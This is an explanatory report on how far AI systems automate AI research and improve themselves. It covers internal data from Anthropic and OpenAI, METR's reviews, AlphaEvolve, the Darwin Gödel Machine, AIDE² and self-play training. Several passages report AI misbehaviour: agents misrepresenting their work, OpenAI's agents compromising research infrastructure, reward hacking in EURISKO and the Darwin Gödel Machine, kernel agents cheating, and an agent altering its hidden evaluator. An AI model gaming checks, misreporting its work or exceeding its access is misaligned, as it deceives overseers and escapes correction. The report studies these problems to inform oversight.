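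People still check the code, but there is so much more of it to read that human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it enters the codebase. When the company tested its automated reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai. Many staff think that in late 2025 Claude's code was harder for other engineers to understand and build on than human code, and that the two are now about equal, but not all of them agree.

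### Running experiments

AI can now do better than people when someone else has set the goal and decided how to measure success. Anthropic repeats the same test with every model release. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

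A 52-fold speedup is unlikely in training a real model, because the possible gain depends on how inefficient the code was at the start, and companies have already worked hard on the code for their largest training runs. Anthropic warns against relying on the absolute figure. The comparisons are more reliable, since each model and the human researcher started from the same code. By those comparisons, the models went from slightly worse than a skilled person at this kind of task to far better within a year.

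AI systems have also improved on public tests of related skills. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper from the original code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company's stock of chips had also grown a great deal, so AI agents may account for only part of the increase. Some smaller changes are easier to attribute to agents. Attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help researchers fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in a main channel for asking other teams for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Researchers now seem to take many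 of these problems to an agent first.

### Interpreting results and choosing the next step

Research consists largely of small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well AI models make these decisions, using real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on questions such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher's choice had sent the session off course. It showed various models only what had happened up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better suggestion.

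Anthropic tested whether its models could suggest a better next step than a researcher had chosen, using moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Even a mediocre adviser would look good on moments selected this way. On 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

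Neither score shows how a model would do over a whole project. Assuming the two sets are typical of researchers' bad and good decisions, Mythos Preview would, by a rough calculation, choose better than the researcher more than half the time only if the researcher went wrong at over two-thirds of decisions. Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that, so the test does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. Claude could still give them a useful second opinion when they are stuck, provided they can recognise when that is.

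The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, since both models were tested on the same decisions. With 129 cases, each score has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The models have probably improved, but two scores this imprecise are not enough to extrapolate a trend with confidence.

AI systems have a mixed record at finding out why an experiment went wrong, which is also part of interpreting results. Claude solved the case of the crashing training jobs in two hours. But Chan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, report that the model fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. They also note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. In research this is worse than an ordinary failure, because a false positive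 can mislead the people who rely on it for weeks.

### Ideas, and the choice of questions

In its most ambitious test, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a whole research project on a problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. To study this, researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong, and measure how well it does. The floor is the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap between them that it recovers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would have recovered half the gap.

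Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97%, proposing hypotheses, designing every experiment and sharing their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of compute, or some $22 an hour. Giving the humans more time would have made the comparison fairer. But a company that wants the answer cares more about cost and speed, and a larger team of researchers working the same number of hours would have cost far more.

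Two other limits matter more. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys, so a near-perfect score on the test problem did not mean the real one was solved. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could try many ideas and keep whatever raised the score. Much of the difficulty in research is finding a problem where a higher score would mean real progress.

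There is other evidence that AI can contribute ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. They also describe an automated system that produced ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. They call this an early proof of concept. Workshops generally accept weaker papers than the conferences that host them.

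Models are worse at setting goals than at reaching them. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in judging which goals to pursue, in both engineering and research. Chan and colleagues also note that models with good benchmark scores do not always make people more productive in practice.

At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company sorted its agents' output into categories developed by Epoch AI and found that every type of work had grown between January and August 2026. Writing research and infrastructure code dominated in January, and technical help and monitoring runs have grown notably since. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. This is consistent with people making the decisions but doesn't prove that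 they do, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models produce, and a decision takes far fewer tokens than a program.

Anthropic describes the remaining human advantage as research taste, which means knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so choosing among them has become more important. The obvious objection to the company's account of fast-growing automation is that this choice may determine progress, in which case an AI that does everything else would still only be assisting human researchers.

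Anthropic has two replies. One is that AI research rarely advances through great insights. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The other is that AI systems speed up research even if they never acquire taste, because people who no longer write code or run experiments can direct many more projects at once.

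The second reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it describes amplification. For a runaway, AI would also have to take over a growing share of the decisions about what research to do. Anthropic suspects that research taste may be like explaining jokes, an ability that models lacked for a while and then acquired. The rising score on the next-step test is slight evidence for this, but the test involves choosing the next step within a project that someone else has set up, which is much less than choosing the project.

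### Training and evaluating the next model

Improvements enter the next model through training, and the best evidence about AI's role in training comes from the weeks METR spent inside Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Bot Mutiny's news summary of the assessment, reports that METR concluded AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. METR based its conclusions on about fifteen staff interviews and on internal data, and it could not publicly describe what it had learned about the remaining bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more for training than for coding.

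AI does help with training in smaller ways. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that early versions of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped debug that model's own training, and AI agents at the company now spend increasing effort monitoring training runs. This work keeps runs from failing, but it doesn't include choosing the training data or deciding which new methods to use.

People can also stop a training run, as OpenAI did in 2026. On July 20, after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reward-based training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted its Astra model further because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power going to models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but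 work on other models offset about 85% of the drop, so nearly all of the company's research computing stayed in use.

Developers also rely partly on AI to evaluate new models. OpenAI uses agents that can run code to evaluate its future models, and Anthropic uses Claude as the judge in several of its measurements. AI also helps to monitor agents while they work. IT之家 reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic checked more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system scans records of completed work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

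AI companies test whether new models can automate research, but the tests are becoming less useful as models reach the top of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the tests of its autonomy, so Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The sample was very small for such an important question, and the respondents were judging their own employer's model.

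In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that publicly available models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are getting harder to measure.

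### Where the loop still passes through people

AI agents can now do many short stretches of AI research without a person, including work that used to take up much of a researcher's day. An agent can write code, run it, read the error, correct the code and run it again for hours. If the goal comes with a reliable score, agents can also propose the next experiment, as they did in the weak-supervision project, and they can beat skilled people at improving the score.

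People still make the decisions that connect one stage of the work to the next. They choose the problem and decide what will count as success. They review much of the code, or at least decide how far to trust the automated reviewer. They judge whether a result from a small experiment is worth trying in a large model, and they decide whether to train that model, pause it or release it. The larger loop is running, since code that Claude writes today goes into the systems that will train later Claude models, but it still depends on people. Anthropic found no work at AL5, which suggests that no type of research task in its sample had yet become fully independent of them.

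Human involvement can also weaken before it disappears. A researcher who supervises four agents at once knows less about each piece of work than one who wrote the code herself. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Someone in that position still approves the work, so a survey of job titles or a count of decisions would record human involvement. But neither the 26% figure nor the number of agent-workdays measures whether that person would notice a serious mistake.

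Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, think that AI may well complete AI research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028, though they call the extrapolations behind that date tentative. Such a system would automate the step from idea to result for most projects. It would not necessarily automate the step from a result to the next question, because a person could still choose the question that starts each months-long project. Companies could show whether this second step is being automated by publishing data on how often they let an agent choose the question and how those projects turn out compared with the ones people choose. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a comparison for its research as a whole.

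## Programs that improve their own code, prompts and tools

A smaller loop can run for days without people, unlike the research loop inside AI companies. A language model proposes changes to some code, a test scores the changed versions, and the next proposals start from the best ones. The agent proposing the changes can be working on its own code, which is the closest any published system comes to Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that redesigns itself. Researchers have published these runs in detail, so outsiders can see how much each one improved the code.

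### Propose, run, score, keep

Most of these systems use some version of the algorithm behind AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it, the algorithm imitates natural selection:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a first program that solves it (usually badly), and an evaluator, which is a program that gives every attempt a score.
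2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and asks a language model to change them.
3. It runs the changed programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. It adds the best ones to its collection and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs because one with a mediocre score today may lead to a much better one later. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it also considers features such as a program's length and complexity, which helps keep the collection varied.

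The first step can take longer than all the others. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

Two later systems apply the algorithm to agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine is from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, and AIDE² is from the start-up Weco.

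| System | What the loop rewrites | What stays fixed during a run |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program for a problem that people have chosen | The language models, the search method, the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's tools and way of working | The language models, the rule for choosing which agent to modify, the coding tests |
| AIDE² | A research agent's search method, prompts and memory | The language models, the agent that proposes the rewrites, the scored tasks |

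None of the three modifies a model's weights during a run. How much they support the fear of runaway self-improvement depends mainly on whether the improved system gets better at making improvements or only at its task.

### The Gödel machine

The self-rewriting systems descend from a 2003 design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His Gödel machine, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarises it, would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite would increase its expected utility, meaning how well it could expect to achieve its goal. Such proofs are infeasible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent, which seems obviously beneficial but may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. Later systems therefore make the change and test the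 result. This made them possible to build but gave up the guarantee that a proof would provide, since a change that does well on the test may still do harm elsewhere.

### How much AlphaEvolve saved in training its own models

On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. It made one of the kernels used in that training (small programs that carry out a basic calculation on a chip) 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

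A kernel that runs 23% faster needs about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of the whole training run, the kernel must have taken about 5% of it. Even cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved only about 5%, so AlphaEvolve could not repeat this success many times.

Developers have improved efficiency 700-fold in the seven years since GPT-2, or about 1% every four days on average. The 1% saving from one pass through the loop was therefore equal to about four days of ordinary progress.

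The loop would sustain itself only if each saving led to another at least as large. A 1% cut in training time would let Google train its next Gemini for about 1% longer at the same cost. That slightly better model would then have to find a further 1% saving that its predecessor would have missed, which seems very unlikely. Almost all of the improvement from one Gemini to the next comes from sources other than AlphaEvolve, though AlphaEvolve benefits from it.

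The time this saves engineers may be worth more. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel used to take weeks of expert effort and now takes days of automated experiments. That is amplification, since the engineers can spend the time on other work. AlphaEvolve's programs got better, but recursion requires AlphaEvolve itself to improve. That would happen only through a better Gemini, and the 2025 announcement includes no measurement of this effect.

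Savings can be larger on code that fewer specialists have worked on. Schmid (2026), in an essay also called *Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set to work on the training code of a small language model. The agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 useful changes. Together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's quality by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, which is about a sixth of a doubling in speed.

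### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

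After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, with what Zhang, Hu and colleagues call "significant API costs". Later agents could view chosen lines of a file instead of the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used a second model to pick the best. The final agent roughly equalled the best human-designed open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked, but it was worse than the best closed ones.

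This system comes closest to passing the test of recursion. In a comparison run, the original simple agent made every change, with no improved agents taking over. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. Better coding agents were apparently also better at rewriting agents. But the comparison shows only that the improved agents kept making progress where the original stalled, which is a much weaker finding than progress speeding up.

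The frozen model also limited what the rewriting could achieve. When the researchers replaced it with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the tasks without further rounds of rewriting, while the first agent solved 19% with the same model. Better tools and a better model seem to reinforce each other, so a loop that improves only the tools could still contribute to the larger loop in which companies build new models.

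An agent that scores well may not produce good descendants, and two successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine address this more directly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent partly by how well all its descendants perform. The other, Hyperagents, can also rewrite the procedure that produces its rewrites. According to Schmid, some of its changes, such as better ways to store memories, helped in later runs and on other tasks, although it did not control the scoring code.

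### AIDE² and the ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that tries to improve an AI research agent through two nested loops. In the inner loop, the research agent receives code, a measure of quality and a fixed dollar budget, and tries to improve the code. Its tasks include training models, solving programming-contest problems and improving the prompts and tools of other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system runs each new version on all the tasks and keeps it only if it beats the best version so far. The research agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the outer loop judges it by a second set that the agent cannot see.

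In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's commercial agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years. Every version had the same budget, so the gain did not come from spending more. Some of it probably came from shorter prompts. The first agent reread its entire history at every step. The last one read a brief summary instead, so its prompts were up to about 50 times shorter, which left money for more attempts.

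Two repeat runs kept only two and four rewrites, fewer than the best-known run. That run's final agent still matched or beat the commercial agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a task unlike anything in the run.

Weco's human-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites, so these results do not show that AIDE² became better at making improvements. The successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of speeding up. There was little reason to expect a speedup, since the same agent and model made every proposal.

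Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test to see whether an improved agent was better than the human-built one at improving other agents. They gave the outer-loop job to the fifth of the seven improved agents in three runs of 50 steps and to the human-built agent in three more, all starting from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs each are too few to tell whether that was luck, and more would have been prohibitively expensive. The researchers call the result inconclusive. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) quotes Weco as saying in July that it was "not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

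AIDE² took about two hours per proposal, while developing a new model can take months. Most of the cost went on testing the proposals, which is hard to skip when more than nine in ten fail. The speed of this loop therefore depends mainly on how long it takes to test whether a rewrite helped.

### Why the evaluator has to stay out of reach

The loop can run without people because it has an evaluator that it cannot alter. The model can make dozens of bad proposals, and the system discards them automatically. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and ranked evaluators by trustworthiness, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work. They observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluators are most trustworthy.

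Even when the evaluation is sound, choosing the agent with the highest score can reward luck. If 20 equally good agents each have a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, they will score 50% on average, but the best of them will typically score about 62%. A system that makes that agent the new standard records a large improvement where there was none, and a later agent that is really better may fail to beat the lucky score. Tests on fresh tasks, such as Weco's outside benchmarks, guard against this.

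A fixed evaluator also limits the loop, because an agent gets no further guidance from a test once it has mastered everything the test can distinguish. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system that tries to get past this limit by improving the evaluator along with the agent. It keeps the evaluator fixed for a while, then replaces it if a new one does better on trusted examples with known answers. In one experiment, agents that write scientific papers got 1.78 to 1.86 times as many acceptances from a panel of AI judges. In another, the graders became 9% more accurate when checked against correct answers. The second result is more convincing, because AI judges may accept more papers without the papers being better. The method raises the limit on improvement, but the system must still be kept from influencing the trusted examples.

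The more serious problem is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that EURISKO, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb, learned to fake contributions in its list of who had discovered what. The Darwin Gödel Machine got around a check meant to detect made-up output, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026). In a self-improving system, every later version can inherit a successful trick.

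Weco tested for reward hacking on a kind of task that AIDE² had not used in its run. Agents tried to speed up kernels and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into full training programs to measure how much of the speedup remained. The first agent cheated in 55% of cases and the last in 32%, although nobody had told the loop to reduce cheating. Hidden scores may partly explain the drop, since a trick that raises only the visible score gives an agent no advantage. Weco's commercial agent cheated in 39% of cases, but out of 38 cases that is only three more than the last agent.

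The agent was also not fully separated from its evaluator. One of the hidden scoring programs had a bug that made it crash on every test case if a single one failed, and the last agent's code included a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the evaluation when it could have exploited it. The patch does look harmless, but it shows that the agent's code could affect how the hidden test ran. Some of the rise in the agent's grade may also have come from the patch rather than better research, which is another reason to give more weight to the outside benchmarks.

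Stricter barriers can work very well. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Weco's Zhengyao Jiang described a run where a loosely designed interface leaked test data to an agent in 13 ways. A strict interface reduced reward hacking to zero. But designers have to think of these barriers, and a more capable agent may find openings they missed.

### Bounded and open-ended loops

Chen and colleagues divide the field into bounded self-refinement and open-ended RSI. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator and eventually levels off. Open-ended RSI also changes the criteria for improvement or the process that produces it, with no fixed standard outside the loop. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study the bounded kind, usually with an automatic score and a person who checks the outcome. Companies' unpublished work could look different, but a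 survey can't cover it.

A bounded loop can still improve a great deal if the score set by its fixed evaluator has enough room to rise. An agent that solves every task in a 60-task test can't score any higher, but the compute needed to train a model to a given standard may have much further to fall. A loop that kept getting better at reducing that compute could accelerate for a long time without changing its goal. Open-ended loops are more worrying because a system able to redefine success could drift away from what people wanted while its scores kept rising.

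A second survey with the same main title, published in September (Wen, 2026), concludes that some systems have, in limited settings, become better at producing their next improvements, but that nobody has yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Companies are investing in recursive self-improvement (RSI) anyway. Sakana AI opened a laboratory for RSI in June 2026. Its announcement listed six earlier projects, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, but no results from the laboratory itself. The company acknowledges that some self-modifications pass benchmarks and then fail in real use. Jeff Clune, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which raised more than $650 million within a few months. Clune, interviewed for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10%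 within two years and 50% within five. In the same article, Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, argues that verification is "the real gap" because AI is still not good enough at judging its own results.

Some of the newest work makes agents cheaper to run. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) used automated search to find a scaffold that performs about as well as the original with 45–49% less token traffic, at about two-thirds of the cost. Testing takes up much of these loops, so cheaper agents could allow more rounds for the same money.

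Other researchers also train the model itself. *ScienceBuddy* (Yang, 2026) alternates between improving an agent's scaffold and training the model inside it. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) does something similar for open-ended tasks that are hard to check. A model designs teams of agents, judges their work, and then trains on the records they produce. After two rounds, it achieved 1.2 to 1.6 times the performance per token of output on four public benchmarks. Tang argues that each improved model also designs and judges better in the next round. If so, the loop would pass the test of recursion, but two rounds are too few to show whether the gains grow or shrink. The method also relies on a model's judgement of its own work, which Chen and colleagues rank as the weakest kind of evaluator.

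## Models trained on what models produce

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold doesn't change the model's weights. Developers already create a feedback loop that does change them when they train models on synthetic data, meaning problems, answers or grades that a model wrote. This loop can make a model better, stall after a few rounds or make the model worse, depending mainly on what enters the loop from outside. A model trained on a random sample of its own answers, right and wrong alike, can at best learn to keep answering as before. To improve, it needs something that separates the good answers from the bad.

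### Learning from checked attempts

The most reliable way to separate them is a program that checks answers. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous in January 2025 with its R1 model, and many later reasoning models use some version of it. One round goes like this:

1. The model receives a question whose answer the developer already knows, such as a mathematics problem.
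2. It writes several attempts, each with its own reasoning.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one.
4. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The updated model then writes the attempts for the next round. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's "zero" variant, which starts from a model that has not first imitated worked examples of reasoning. All the new information therefore comes from the questions and the answer key, which people still supply.

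The method can only reinforce what a model sometimes gets right. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, eight attempts have a 57% chance of including a correct one. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance is below 1%, and the model learns nothing from nearly every round on that problem. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an open dispute over whether such training creates new abilities or only brings out abilities the model already had.

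Gains can run out quickly. *EvoCoT* (2025) had models write reasoning to connect given questions and answers, then trained them on it. One small model's average score rose from 63.6 to 66.7 over two rounds, then stopped improving. Another's rose from 51.2 to 53.5, then slipped to 52.9. A weaker model gained slightly in the first round and got worse in the next two.

Even a reliable check on a model's outputs does not guarantee stable training. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on programming tasks with a genuine pass-or-fail test, and their success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero.

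### Models that set their own problems

People can write only so many good questions, so researchers have tried letting the model write them too. This is called self-play. Its most famous success is AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero always had a reliable outside signal because the rules of the game determined who won.

Zhao and colleagues used the programming language Python in place of the rules. Their model first acts as a proposer, writing a short program and an input for it. Python runs the program, and the result becomes the correct answer. The model then acts as a solver. Depending on the task, it has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. The solver gets a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward rises with the solver's failure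 rate, but is zero if the solver always fails. For example, the proposer gets 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right in two attempts out of eight. This favours hard problems that the model can still sometimes solve.

The researchers supplied a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A coding model with 7 billion weights still raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. It gained most in mathematics, although it trained only on coding problems during this stage. The new information came from running programs in Python, which showed what they did. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this stage, since the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

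R-Zero, another self-play system, does without Python. It takes the most common answer among several attempts as the correct one. That works while the majority is usually right, but nothing outside the model can correct a mistake that most of its attempts share. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each, and all six rose, levelled off and declined. R-Zero's results on 500 mathematics problems kept out of training were typical:

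| Round | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The last column suggests why accuracy declined. The model kept training on solutions it could already produce, and they became less varied. Wang and colleagues measured how much was new in each round by training a small language model on the previous round's problems and answers, then testing how much harder the new ones were to predict. For R-Zero, the difference fell to zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, an alarm based on this measure went off one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping soon after the alarm raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. A developer can therefore avoid the decline,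 but only by ending the loop or bringing in something new.

A small amount of human data can improve self-training. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added about 11,600 examples, 5% of a set of 232,000 from the web. A model with 8 billion weights scored 49.9 before training, 53.7 after R-Zero and 56.7 with the added examples. That was slightly better than a model trained on the whole set, and the model plateaued later than with R-Zero. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the outside information comes from a search engine, which the model uses to answer questions it has set itself. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reports improvement over more than 250 training steps, compared with 45 for R-Zero's solver, and attributes this to the quality of the questions its system keeps producing.

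### Bad problems can ruin a good check

A model that writes its own problems can write useless ones. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when useless ones reach the training data. Their model had to predict the output of Python programs it had written, and at the start it was right about 14% of the time. A filter let a program into the training data only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%, even when the reward depended only on how well the model's attempts agreed with one another rather than on the true output.

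Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward, including the one based on the true output. The model had begun to write programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays a number, so even the true output taught it nothing useful. When rewarded for agreement, the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In a simpler artificial language where every program has one definite output, training without the filter did no harm as long as the reward used true answers, but the agreement reward still led to collapse.

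The damage can take a while to show up in test accuracy. When 5% of the faulty programs got through the filter, accuracy barely changed, but the gap between how often the model's attempts agreed and how often they were right grew from 16 to 44 percentage points during training. Accuracy was still 65% when 20% of the faulty programs got through, but only 0.4% when 40% did. Even with a perfect filter, progress stopped late in the run, when fewer than 1% of the proposed problems were entering the training data.

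In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in formal mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every step of a proof. Their system rewarded one model for writing theorems that another could prove, but only some of the time. Over a long training run, the theorems became lengthy and convoluted, with many alternatives joined by "or". The proofs were valid, but practising on these theorems helped little with other problems. The researchers therefore added a third model, which scores each new theorem for clarity and for relevance to a target theorem that the system hasn't yet proved.

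After 200 rounds, Bailey and colleagues' model with 7 billion weights had proved more of the 3,323 targets than a model with 671 billion weights. But the larger model had only four attempts at each target, while the smaller one had made about 1,600 and had trained on its successes. In a fairer comparison, self-play eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. Even so, the curve the researchers fitted to their results levels off with about a third of all the targets unproved.

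In theory, growth could last longer. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network and show that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the network is well connected. But that number is a poor measure of ability, since many of the theorems could be variations on the same result. Real systems also tend to drift towards artificially complex theorems, so Chen and Li propose a way to keep the theorems diverse.

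A runaway would require better models to gain more from each round. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models gained more from their method. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. In Yu and colleagues' tests with 5% human data, the smaller model gained more than the larger one (8.8 points against 6.8), though higher scores are harder to raise. Neither comparison settles the question, because the loop did not produce the larger models; people had paid to train them. When researchers have followed one model through successive rounds, its gains have usually shrunk. These models are small by the standards of the leading companies, which publish little about their own training loops.

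### AI feedback as the reward

Most chatbot requests have no answer key to check against, so developers either pay people to say which of two answers is better or ask a model. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a model. People write a short list of principles, and the model criticises and revises its own answers using them, then trains on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and these choices become the reward in a further phase of training. The principles supply the new information, and everything else depends on the model's existing ability to judge answers. The method therefore works best where recognising a good answer is easier than writing one.

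Self-rewarding language models, which appeared in 2024, go further by having the same model write the answers and grade them. Training on the grades is supposed to improve the model at both tasks. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted case of a truly recursive training loop.

A model tends to make the same mistakes when judging text as when writing it. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites evidence that rewards based on a model's own confidence favour the errors it is most sure of. Separate AI judges have limits too. They agree with people about 80% of the time, and when a model is trained hard enough against any learned judge, its real quality peaks and then falls while its score keeps rising. The survey also describes an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. Without outside feedback, the amount of new content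 in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step in the third round was enough to get them adding new content again.

### Why mathematics and code come first

In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. A test can reject a faulty program in a second, and Lean can check a proof that took days to find. A model can therefore make millions of attempts and learn from the few that work. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 69% of the 45 self-improving systems it surveyed rely on a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an exact answer.

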